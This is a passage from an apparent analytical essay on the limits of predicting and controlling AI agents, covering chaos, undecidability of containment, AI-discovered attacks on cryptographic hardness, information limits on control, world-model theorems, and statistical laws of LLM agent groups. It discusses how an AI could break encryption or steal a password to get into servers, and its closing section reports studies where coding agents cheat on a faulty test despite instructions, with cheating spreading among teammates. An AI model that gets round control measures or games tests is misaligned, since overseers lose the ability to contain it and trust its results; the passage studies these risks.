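| 20 days | 0.003 degrees |
| 30 days | 0.0001 degrees |

In this example, each extra 10 days of forecast requires measurements 32 times as precise. A superintelligent forecaster with instruments a thousand times better than ours could predict only 20 days further ahead. The real atmosphere is harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Meteorologists generally put the limit for detailed forecasts at around two weeks.

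This limit is certain for any system whose errors grow this way, and weather forecasters already work close to it. It applies only to detailed predictions. Anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January, and an agent that can correct its course, like the driver on the way to the airport, may not need a forecast. So chaos would stop an AI from planning a year ahead around the weather on a particular day, but not from achieving a goal it can steer towards.

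The limit also applies to anyone trying to predict the agent. If an AI trader decides what to buy by looking at the weather, nobody can forecast its purchases further ahead than they can forecast the weather.

### Why there is no perfect safety test

For some questions about programs, no amount of precision or computing power would be enough. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem, and the proof is short:

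1. Suppose such a program, H, exists.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it gets its own text as input. If the answer is yes, D runs for ever. If the answer is no, D stops.
3. Now give D its own text. If D stops, it runs for ever, and if it runs for ever, it stops. This is impossible, so H can't exist.

Rice's theorem extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. If some programs have a behavioural property, such as never printing the word "attack", and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

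In 2021, Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the halting problem to superintelligent AI. For any harmless program P, one can write a second program that runs P and then harms people if P stops. A perfect test for harmful programs would therefore determine whether P stops. No algorithm can do that for every P, so no perfect test for harm exists, and any containment method that relies on one is impossible.

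The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is sound, but it rules out much less than the title suggests. It rules out only a test that gives the right answer for every possible program. Developers need to check only the programs they plan to run, and they can reject any program they can't verify. They can also write programs in a form that makes verification easier. Engineers have proved, for example, that the operating system kernel seL4 does what its specification requires.

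Real computers also have finite memory, so whether a program on one will stop is decidable in principle. The program can be run until it either stops or returns to an earlier state, which means it will loop forever. This could take far too long in practice, since even 1,000 bits of memory have about 10^301 possible states. For a large neural network, a more immediate obstacle is that nobody can write a precise specification of "harm" to check it against.

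Undecidability limits AI systems in the same way. However intelligent an AI is, it can't have a method that verifies every possible successor, though it may be able to verify the one it plans to build.

### Problems that may not be hard

Physical limits can rule out a brute-force attack. Suppose an AI tries to break into a server by testing every possible 256-bit key, and each attempt erases one bit. At Landauer's limit, testing all the keys with a gigawatt of power would take about 10^40 years. But the server is safe only if there is also no fast way to find the key without testing them all. Cryptographers have rarely been able to prove this, so they rely on the fact that many clever people have looked for such a method and failed.

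In October 2026 AI refuted one of the best-known assumptions of this kind, the exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding values for n true-or-false variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts, or about 10^30 for 100 variables. The hypothesis holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero, so a better algorithm could at most reduce the exponent by a constant factor.

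An OpenAI model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly as n × log log n / √(log n). Anthropic released its own refutation of the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) soon afterwards. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes a simpler 18-page proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass.

Researchers had derived many other lower bounds from the hypothesis. One was that no method can find k people in a large network who all know each other much faster than checking every group of k. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that such bounds may still be true, although the hypothesis no longer supports them. The new algorithm yields no new results for some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities.

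The claimed refutation of ETH also doesn't help anyone solve 3-SAT in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. An assumption about hardness can therefore be false without affecting what agents can do.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematical results of October 2026 included an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than the one a standard method gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as 3-SAT. This limit is still conditional, because it matters only if 3-SAT itself is hard enough.

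### The lattice results of November 2026

Quantum computers could break much of the encryption now in use, so cryptographers have been preparing replacements. The main ones rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points, in hundreds of dimensions. Breaking these schemes involves problems like finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy in two dimensions but seems very hard in hundreds. The US standards ML-KEM, for exchanging keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, use structured lattices, whose extra algebraic patterns make the schemes more efficient.

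On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published an AI-discovered quantum algorithm that exploits these patterns. For certain structured lattices, it runs in quasi-polynomial time, about n^(log n) up to constant factors in the exponent, where n is the size of each structured component. Cryptographers had believed that the running time would grow much faster. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) concluded that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers. Years earlier, he had asked why the standards didn't use unstructured lattices, which need larger keys but give an attacker less to exploit.

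The standards are still unbroken, however. Anthropic showed the work in advance to members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the new attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far from practical.

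Both conclusions can be true because of the constants in the formula. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use n = 256. If all the constants were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, the attack would take 256^8 = 2^64 steps, which would be alarming. The group found that the real cost is far above 2^1000 quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the standards. The formula describes what happens as n grows, but standardised schemes keep n at 1,024 or below, as Ryan (2026) notes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. More secure versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add components instead of enlarging them.

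NIST (2026), the US standards agency, also said it remained confident in its standards. But CIRG expects the attack to improve, and nobody knows whether the improvements will make the versions in use easier to break. Anthropic reported no better attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other results strengthen the case for using such lattices.

Other cryptographic systems may be more vulnerable. On 2 December US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the accompanying guidance told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several common methods, but didn't say that anyone had broken them. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the guidance that 256-bit elliptic curves,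 which protect much of the internet, are probably broken or weaker than cryptographers thought, though this is one expert's reading. The evidence is firmer for HAWK, a newer signature scheme that no production system used. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened it.

Of these limits, computational hardness bears most directly on whether people can control an AI, because they may use encryption to keep it out of a server or stop it from forging an instruction. It is also among the least certain, since the evidence for it is largely that people have failed to find attacks, and AI systems are now finding some that people missed. CIRG recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical foundations and designing systems so that operators can replace a broken scheme quickly. An AI would have to break every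 scheme in a well-designed combination, though it could still get in by stealing a password.

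## Information limits on control, and what competence implies about an agent's internal model

An AI that steals a password may learn only 50 bits of information and gain control of a whole server. Landauer's limit gives the minimum heat released by erasing those bits. A separate limit, from information theory, bounds how much control an agent can gain from knowing them. We can also use related theorems to deduce what an agent must know if it succeeds at a task.

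Entropy measures uncertainty. If each outcome x has probability p(x), the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a dial whose pointer is equally likely to be at any of eight positions has 3 bits. The mutual information between two quantities is the average amount by which learning one reduces the entropy of the other. Learning which half of the dial the pointer is in leaves four equally likely positions, or 2 bits of entropy, so it provides 1 bit of information.

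### Too few responses

In the 1950s, the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby proposed the law of requisite variety, which limits how far a regulator can narrow the range of outcomes. Suppose any of eight disturbances can occur, and a regulator sees which one it is but has only two responses. It must then use one response for at least four of the disturbances. Ashby assumed that different disturbances met by the same response lead to different outcomes, so at least four outcomes remain possible. Measured in bits, the disturbances have a variety of 3 and the responses have a variety of 1, which leaves a variety of at least 3 − 1 = 2 in the outcomes.

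For example, if a disturbance can move the dial's pointer to any position from 0 to 7, and the regulator can only leave it there or turn it by four places, the regulator can always get the pointer into positions 0 to 3 but can't narrow the range further. *The Law of Requisite Variety* also subtracts a term for buffering, which weakens disturbances before the regulator acts, as insulation does in a heated house.

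The law depends heavily on Ashby's assumption. A reset button that sends the pointer to 0 from any position produces the same outcome every time with only one response. An AI's off switch works the same way, because an overseer can use it without knowing which of a million plans the AI was following. So however many plans an AI has, its overseers need many responses only if they want to keep it running and each fault requires its own correction.

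### What feedback adds

Ashby's regulator has too few responses, but a regulator can also have too little information. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system. They prove that

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + I,

where both reductions are in the system's entropy and I is the mutual information between the system's state and the controller's. Each bit the controller gathers is worth at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

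Suppose a light is equally likely to be on or off, which is one bit of uncertainty, and a controller can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller can't reduce the uncertainty. With a perfect sensor, it can always turn the light off, which removes the whole bit. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, it supplies 0.53 bits of information about the light, and the controller can remove exactly that much uncertainty.

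The "best reduction without feedback" needs a careful definition, which Touchette and Lloyd give in a longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. Adding two levers to the dial shows why. The left lever moves the pointer to 0 if it is anywhere from 0 to 3, and otherwise leaves it alone. The right lever moves the pointer to 0 if it is anywhere from 4 to 7, and otherwise moves it up by four. Pulling either lever blindly removes 1 of the dial's 3 bits of uncertainty. A controller that knows which half the pointer is in can pull the correct lever and remove all 3, so one bit of information seems to have removed two extra bits of uncertainty.

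The bound still holds, because it uses the best blind reduction from any starting distribution. If the pointer is already known to be in the lower half, the left lever removes 2 bits, so the bound is 2 + 1 = 3 bits. The proof uses the same reasoning, since after an observation the controller acts blindly on a set of possibilities that the observation has narrowed by I bits on average.

The result also applies to chaotic systems. If errors at least double at every step whatever the controller does, the controller must gather at least 1 bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing, so it has to keep observing the system to steer it.

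A controller can achieve low entropy and still fail, though. A heater stuck at full power can make a room's temperature very predictable but far from the target. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), later researchers extended the analysis to convex cost functions, such as the squared distance from a target.

### How much can one bit unlock?

John Wentworth asked whether a similar limit applies to optimisation in general, in his post *How many bits of optimization can one bit of observation unlock?* He measured an agent's influence by how much information its actions can transmit to the outcome, so an agent that can choose freely among eight outcomes has 3 bits of influence. The natural guess was that one bit of observation adds at most one bit of influence.

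In a counterexample in the discussion, a channel can carry a million-bit message, but it outputs zero unless the sender also supplies a random 50-bit password. A sender who has to guess the password transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who knows it transmits about a million bits, so 50 bits of observation add about a million bits of influence.

A single bit can have a similar effect. Suppose the channel works only when a two-position switch is set correctly. A sender who doesn't know the correct position gets half of all messages through, so learning that one bit adds about half a million bits. With longer messages, the gain has no upper limit. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) uses a rule of this kind to conclude that the gain can be arbitrarily large.

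This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how predictable a controller can make the outcome. If the sender always transmits the same message, the output is either that message or zero, so not knowing the switch position creates at most 1 bit of uncertainty for the observation to remove.

The information an agent has also limits its chance of success at a fixed task. An agent that can't see k bits can guess them, and its guess will be right with probability at least 1/2^k. Seeing the bits can therefore multiply its best chance of success by at most 2^k. If an agent's best chance is one in a million, 10 more bits can't raise it above about one in a thousand.

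This bound is as certain as any in physics, and we can apply it without knowing how the agent works. But a page of text contains well over a thousand bits, enough to allow the chance of success to rise from almost zero to near certainty. The bound would constrain an AI only if people kept nearly all the relevant information from it, but current models train on much of the internet.

### Must a good regulator be a model?

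Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, tried to infer an agent's structure from its success. If the title were true, anyone who saw an agent control something well could conclude that the agent had a model of it. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* reports that Conant and Ashby's paper has over 1,700 citations, but that people still dispute whether it proves what its title claims.

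In the theorem, the system's state S and the regulator's action R together determine an outcome Z. Roger Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of Z. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action when the system is in the same state.

To prove this, suppose that a regulator sometimes produces one outcome and sometimes another in the same state. It could lower the entropy by shifting probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall, so it isn't optimal. An optimal regulator may still vary its action in a given state, but only between actions with the same outcome, and it would do just as well by always choosing the same one.

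So "being a model" means only that the action is a function of the state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) note in *General agents contain world models* that this function could assign the same action to every state. A regulator that always takes the same action would therefore count as a model if that action were optimal. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state directly, so the regulator doesn't have to reconstruct it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth calls the original paper's title and summary perhaps "the most misleading" he has seen in mathematics. *thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main theorem correct but trivial.

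Conant and Ashby acknowledged some of their theorem's limits. They stated their definition of success and said that a needlessly complicated regulator can be just as successful without being a model. But the theorem is too weak to support their conclusion that the brain must learn by forming models.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model. The paper keeps part of the original intuition that a good regulator must have a model, by showing that an observer can interpret a successful regulator as if it had one. That may help the observer, but it's a weaker claim than saying the regulator actually contains a model.

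Wentworth's repair adds memory. His regulator receives some data, keeps a summary of it, and only later learns which task it faces. A student preparing for an exam is in a similar position if she can bring notes but not the textbook. Four conditions force the summary to be a model:

- The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
- The information arrives in at least two stages.
- The regulator stores as little as it can.
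- The possible tasks are varied enough that any difference in what the data imply about the system would change the best decision in at least one of them.

Under these conditions, the summary must contain exactly the probabilities that the data support for each state of the system. The regulator would do worse at some task if the summary merged two sets of data that imply different probabilities, and it would store more information than it needs if the summary distinguished sets that imply the same ones.

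This theorem is much better because the model is now something the regulator stores. But it assumes an ideal regulator, whereas a large neural network makes imperfect decisions and isn't forced to keep its memory as small as possible. The theorem's lasting insight is that an agent needs general knowledge when it doesn't know which task is coming.

### Causes and changing conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, show that an agent must know what causes what to cope with enough changes in its conditions. For example, an agent can forecast rain from a barometer because the needle falls before rain. If a child moves the needle by hand, the forecast will fail unless the agent allows for the fact that needles don't cause rain.

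Richens and Everitt represent the environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. The agent makes one decision, which doesn't affect the variables that matter to its utility. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on the values of the others, for example by fixing a gauge's needle at "low". They prove that in almost all such environments, if an agent decides optimally under every random mixture of local interventions, its decisions are enough to determine all the arrows and probabilities among the variables that affect its utility.

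The method is to find the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent earns a point for correctly predicting rain or dry weather. The experimenter makes it rain with probability q and otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells the agent so. If p is the natural chance of rain, the total chance is q + (1 − q)p. An optimal agent switches its prediction to rain when the total chance reaches 50%. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.2.

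The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with an optimal agent, and when regret is small, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it. Weak causal links may be missing from the recovered network. Richens and Everitt also used 1,000 simulated environments, each with only two hidden yes-or-no variables, to test how these errors grow.

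The theorem covers only tasks where the agent's decision doesn't change what it is deciding about, such as classifying images. This excludes most of what people mean by an agent, such as a robot that moves things around. The theorem also assumes that the agent makes good decisions under an enormous range of interventions, and nobody has shown that any real system does.

### Recovering a world model from choices

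*General agents contain world models* covers agents that act over many steps in an environment whose rules don't change. The environment is a finite Markov decision process without rewards, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. Richens and colleagues define a "world model" as an approximation of the probability P of each move from one state to the next, given the agent's action.

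The theorem applies to an agent that accepts goals made up of steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The number of steps is the goal's depth. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot may meet its goal either by repairing a machine through a series of actions or by finding an engineer and raising the alarm. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have a utility function.

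An experimenter can recover the agent's model by giving it carefully chosen alternatives and watching what it does. Suppose a robot's push sometimes opens a sticky door. The experimenter tells the robot to push the door 100 times and commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If a capable robot chooses "more than" when r is 10, chooses "at most" when r is 60, and switches at about 30, the experimenter can infer that the door opens about 30% of the time. Repeating this for every state, action and result gives the whole model without looking inside the robot.

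The error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Depth of goals, n | Largest error if P is 30% | Largest error if P is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 percentage points | 1.5 points |
| 101 | 6.8 points | 0.47 points |
| 10,001 | 0.68 points | 0.047 points |

An agent that can pursue longer goals must encode a more accurate model, even if it often fails. At a depth of 101, raising δ from 0.1 to 0.5 increases the first error only from 6.8 to 9.2 points. But at the same depth, the possible error for an event with a 0.1% chance is nearly five times that chance. An agent could therefore meet the standard while knowing almost nothing about rare accidents, which are often what safety engineers most want to predict.

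Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent needs no such model if it cares only about the next step. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so we can't infer the probabilities from its choices.

The method was tested in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records made them better at deep goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to any of them. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly as 1/√n. This is encouraging because real agents also fail completely at some tasks, but even this small environment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover.

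### What counts as containing a model

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their proof requires the agent to see the full state of the environment. A real assistant can't see its user's intentions or the contents of a locked server. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable and stochastic environments, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) derives what agents must know when they face uncertainty. So the need for full observability looks like a limitation of the first proof rather than of the idea.

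A harder objection is that the theorem shows only that a model can be worked out from the agent's choices. The agent may not "contain" a model in the sense of using one to make those choices. A table listing the best action for every goal and every history would pass the test, and the experimenter's algorithm would turn its entries into a model, although the table involves no planning and stores no probabilities. No physical machine could hold such a table for a rich environment, so a real agent must compress the information somehow, but the theorem doesn't show how.

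*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists several meanings of the term "world model", including video generators and learned simulators. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites Richens and colleagues as proof that general-purpose agents need world models, and trains a language model to simulate the environments agents work in. The theorem by Richens and colleagues doesn't show that an agent has a simulator like this, which can be run separately from the agent.

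The experimenter also needs a list of states before asking about them. This is easy in a 20-state test, but for an AI working in an office, someone must first decide which differences between situations matter. The same coarse-graining problem arises in the power-seeking theorems. A model recovered with the wrong list could miss distinctions that the agent's behaviour depends on.

Despite these objections, the theorem supports a useful prediction. An AI that reliably achieves varied, many-step goals inside a company's network must have encoded a good deal about how that network responds. If it has had no way to learn this beforehand, it will have to explore before it can be reliable, and defenders can watch for that exploration. Richens and colleagues also hope developers will extract internal models from capable agents and use them to check plans for safety.

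Richens and colleagues show that an agent needs strictly more knowledge to adapt to new conditions than to pursue new goals in a fixed environment. If a barometer's needle and the weather always change together, an agent can pursue any goal without knowing which causes the other, but it needs to know once someone starts moving the needle.

Knowing an agent's model of its environment does not reveal what the agent wants. Planning finds a policy from a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal from a model and a policy. Richens and colleagues recover the model from a policy and a goal, so the goal is an input to their method. The method works only because the agent pursues whatever goal the experimenter gives it. An agent protecting a server and an agent trying to break into it could have identical models of the server, and the method would then recover the same probabilities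 from both.

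## Statistical regularities in repeated and collective behaviour

Researchers can also look for laws of behaviour without knowing an agent's goals or information, by recording its actions many times and counting how often each occurs. Several teams have used tools from statistical physics to do this. Some study a language model that repeatedly revises its own output, and others study groups of models that influence each other.

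### Detailed balance

Suppose a city has 100 hire bicycles, with 60 at dock A, 30 at B and 10 at C. Every hour, 6 bicycles go from A to B and 6 go from B to A. Another 3 go each way between B and C, and 3 each way between A and C. This is detailed balance: between any two states, the flow is equal in both directions. In symbols,

π(f) × P(f→g) = π(g) × P(g→f),

where π(f) is the share of bicycles at dock f and P(f→g) is the chance that a bicycle at f moves to g in the next hour. A bicycle at A has a 6/60 = 0.1 chance of going to B. Multiplying the chances around the loop gives the same answer both ways:

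- A→B→C→A: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.003
- A→C→B→A: 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.003

Now suppose 3 extra bicycles an hour go from A to B, 3 from B to C and 3 from C to A. Every dock still keeps the same number of bicycles, but the first product rises to 0.15 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.018 while the second stays at 0.003. A current now runs around the loop, so detailed balance fails. Physicists measure departures from detailed balance by entropy production, which is zero when detailed balance holds. *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain* (2020) applies this measure to brain activity.

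If detailed balance holds, each state has a potential V such that

ln(P(f→g)/P(g→f)) = V(f) − V(g).

In the balanced city, V is 0 at A, 0.69 at B and 1.79 at C, and bicycles collect where V is low. A potential like this would describe an agent compactly. With 645 states, 645 numbers would determine the ratio of forward to backward moves for all 207,690 pairs of states. The potential doesn't determine how fast the moves happen, though. If half as many people made every journey, V would stay the same.

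### A proposed law for language models

Song, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents*, propose that agents built on language models tend towards detailed balance, whatever the model or prompt. In their first experiment, they gave a model a word whose letters add up to 100 (A = 1, B = 2 and so on) and asked for another such word. They collected 20,000 replies from each of three models.

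Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only 5 valid words and Gemini 2.5 Flash only 13, and both kept returning to ATTITUDE. When Song and colleagues started 100 ten-step chains from other words and letter strings, 89 of Claude's chains and 99 of Gemini's reached it. The models' destination is therefore highly predictable, but Claude's replies can't be used to test detailed balance. Its two-way transitions all linked ATTITUDE to another word, so they formed no loops, and some potential would have fitted any transition frequencies.

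GPT-5 Nano explored much more widely, producing 645 words. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words with moves in both directions between every pair. For each triplet, the product of the transition probabilities around the loop was roughly the same in both directions, within sampling error.

Their second agent proposed mathematical formulas to fit a set of data, using several models and prompts. It made 50,228 recorded moves among 7,484 formulas. Song and colleagues estimated a potential for each formula by penalising moves towards higher potential. For pairs of formulas with moves in both directions, the two sides of the equation above had a correlation of 0.92.

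### How strong is the evidence?

This correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Song and colleagues fitted the potential to the same moves it was meant to explain. It also had more adjustable numbers than there were pairs to test. To see how much the fitting could achieve by itself, they repeated the analysis on data with randomly reassigned destinations, and on simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly. They also added three tasks for the open model Qwen2.5-72B, and two control agents whose states were meaningless strings of random digits:

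| Agent | Pairs tested | Randomised data | Real data | Exact balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Words adding up to 100 (GPT-5 Nano) | 329 | 0.15 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Numbers whose digits add up to 15 | 15 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Words whose sum is divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.52 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
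| Random strings (GPT-5 Nano) | 455 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| Random strings (Qwen2.5) | 172 | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.95 |

The formula result is clearly more than an artefact of the fitting. The loop tests, which don't use a fitted potential, also support this. But the extra tasks add little evidence, because two of them have very few pairs and the third, with 240 pairs, has a correlation closer to those of the random controls than to 0.92.

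The tests also leave out most of the moves. In GPT-5 Nano's word task, about 8,800 pairs of words had moves in only one direction, and about 330 had moves in both. A strong current around a loop would show up mainly as one-way moves. Song and colleagues found that most one-way pairs were compatible with their potential, but most of these pairs had only one observed move, which could hardly have contradicted it.

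When the analysis was limited to formulas with at least 50 recorded moves, the correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.82. It should have risen if the law were exact and sampling noise were the only problem, although the remaining pairs may also have covered a narrower range of potentials, which can itself lower a correlation. Approximate balance seems a fair description of these two main agents.

For most real agents, the failure of the random controls matters more. Song and colleagues conclude that detailed balance need not hold when the states have no meaning for the model, or when an agent relies heavily on tools and its surroundings. For example, an office assistant reads a request, drafts a reply, sends it and reads the next request. This loop runs in one direction because the assistant can't unsend the reply.

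The description is also memoryless, like the Markov decision processes in the power-seeking theorems. Song and colleagues defend this on the grounds that agents on long tasks often have to work from a summary of what they have done. However, if the state includes a detailed summary, the agent may never return to the same state, leaving no return moves to count. *Stochastic Thermodynamics for Autoregressive Generative Models* (2026) instead uses a non-Markovian description, which allows for memory, and measures irreversibility in the sequence of tokens.

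Even if the law holds, its constants don't carry over between models. On the same word task, Claude's fitted potential makes ATTITUDE hundreds of times as common as DISCIPLINE in the long run, while Gemini's makes it less than twice as common. Song and colleagues also searched for a formula for the potential of any expression in the fitting task. Under their best formula, which has 49 parameters, 70% of the agent's common moves went towards lower potential. Expressions with lower potential didn't necessarily fit the data better, so the potential describes what the models tend to write rather than how well they do the task.

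Detailed balance may not hold for every kind of repeated use. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model repeatedly paraphrasing its own output ends up cycling through the same texts with a fixed period, even if the prompts or models alternate. Detailed balance allows a cycle between two texts but rules out a one-way cycle through three or more. *A Kinetic Theory of the Gated Self-Evolving LLM Agent* (2026) models agents that edit themselves and keep only the edits that pass a test. It treats them as systems kept permanently out of equilibrium, for which detailed balance would be the wrong starting point.

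### Groups that follow the majority

Physicists have better-tested formulas for groups. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, simulated groups in which every agent is a copy of the same model and supports one of two opinions, A or B. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's opinions and chooses again, with no memory of earlier steps. Let m be the share supporting A minus the share supporting B. The chance that the agent chooses A is close to

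½ × (1 + tanh(β(m + h))),

where β measures how strongly the model follows the majority and h measures its own bias towards A. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The same formula describes atoms in a simple model of a magnet, each of which tends to line up with the rest.

Suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. If the others are evenly split, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If three quarters of them support B, it chooses A only 17% of the time. A group can therefore get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour. The theory says this can happen when β is above 1 and the size of h is below

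√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh(√(1 − 1/β)),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For β = 2 the limit is 0.27, so this group can get stuck. If nearly everyone starts with B, support for B will settle at about 96% and stay there for a very long time.

De Marzo and colleagues fitted the formula to nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control to tea and coffee, and it worked for almost all of them. They then started groups with 95% support for the disfavoured opinion, and the limit correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. The theory also roughly predicted how many stubborn agents are needed to tip a group. These agents never change their opinion. In one experiment, 35 of them converted a group of 50, which kept its new opinion after the stubborn agents left.

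This is a macroscopic law, and researchers can measure its two constants before the group forms. But the simulation makes the prediction fairly easy, because the agents have no memory and respond only to the list of opinions. Once we know how one agent responds, the group's behaviour follows mathematically. The simulation therefore tests whether two numbers are enough to describe that response. "Misalignment" here means only that a group holds the opposite opinion from the one it would reach from an even split, which may be harmless.

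### Do the constants carry over?

The curve has the same shape across models, topics and prompts, but β and h vary. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents could get stuck on about 60% of opinion pairs, compared with about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Rewording the prompt can move a pair across the limit.

Even the direction of the group-size effect differs between studies. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) found that β generally fell as groups grew. Full agreement requires β to exceed roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, so the largest group that could reliably agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't fit the curve. In the 2026 study, β stayed the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents. The two studies used different models and kinds of opinion, so both results may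 be right, but neither supports a general law of group size.

Groups whose agents interact in pairs also have thresholds for changing a convention. In the naming game, two agents at a time each pick a word and score points if the words match. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) found that groups of 24 agents, using letters as the words, settled on one letter without being told to. Adding enough agents that always used a different letter converted the group. The share of such agents needed ranged from 2% for Llama 3 70B to 67% for Llama 2 70B. An earlier experiment with people had put it at 25%.

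Testing an agent on its own may not reveal which convention the group will choose. Llama 3.1 70B agents showed no preference between Q and M on their first move, but groups of them favoured M. The bias appeared only after failed attempts to match. An agent that had tried M and then Q, without a match either time, returned to M 85% of the time. An agent that had tried Q and then M, also without a match, returned to Q only 45% of the time.

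*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) found that larger groups were more predictable, because chance events early on mattered less. Above a certain size, a group that reached agreement always chose the same word. That size ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Given "her" and "his", groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT and Llama agents settled on "his".

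Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that such results could come from the models' training data. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) points to the tipping points and to the collective biases that appear even when individual agents have none. The source of the behaviour matters for prediction mainly in unfamiliar situations, where an agent that had only memorised how the game goes might behave differently.

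In all these experiments, every agent could see or meet every other. In real organisations, each member usually communicates with only some of the others. deCurto and deZarza (2026) found that network structure significantly affected how much language-model agents cooperated in groups of up to 80, so constants from a fully connected group may not apply to groups connected differently.

### How cheating spreads

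*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a more practical kind of influence in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade code designed to get around the tests and required agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

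Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw a cheat still cheated.

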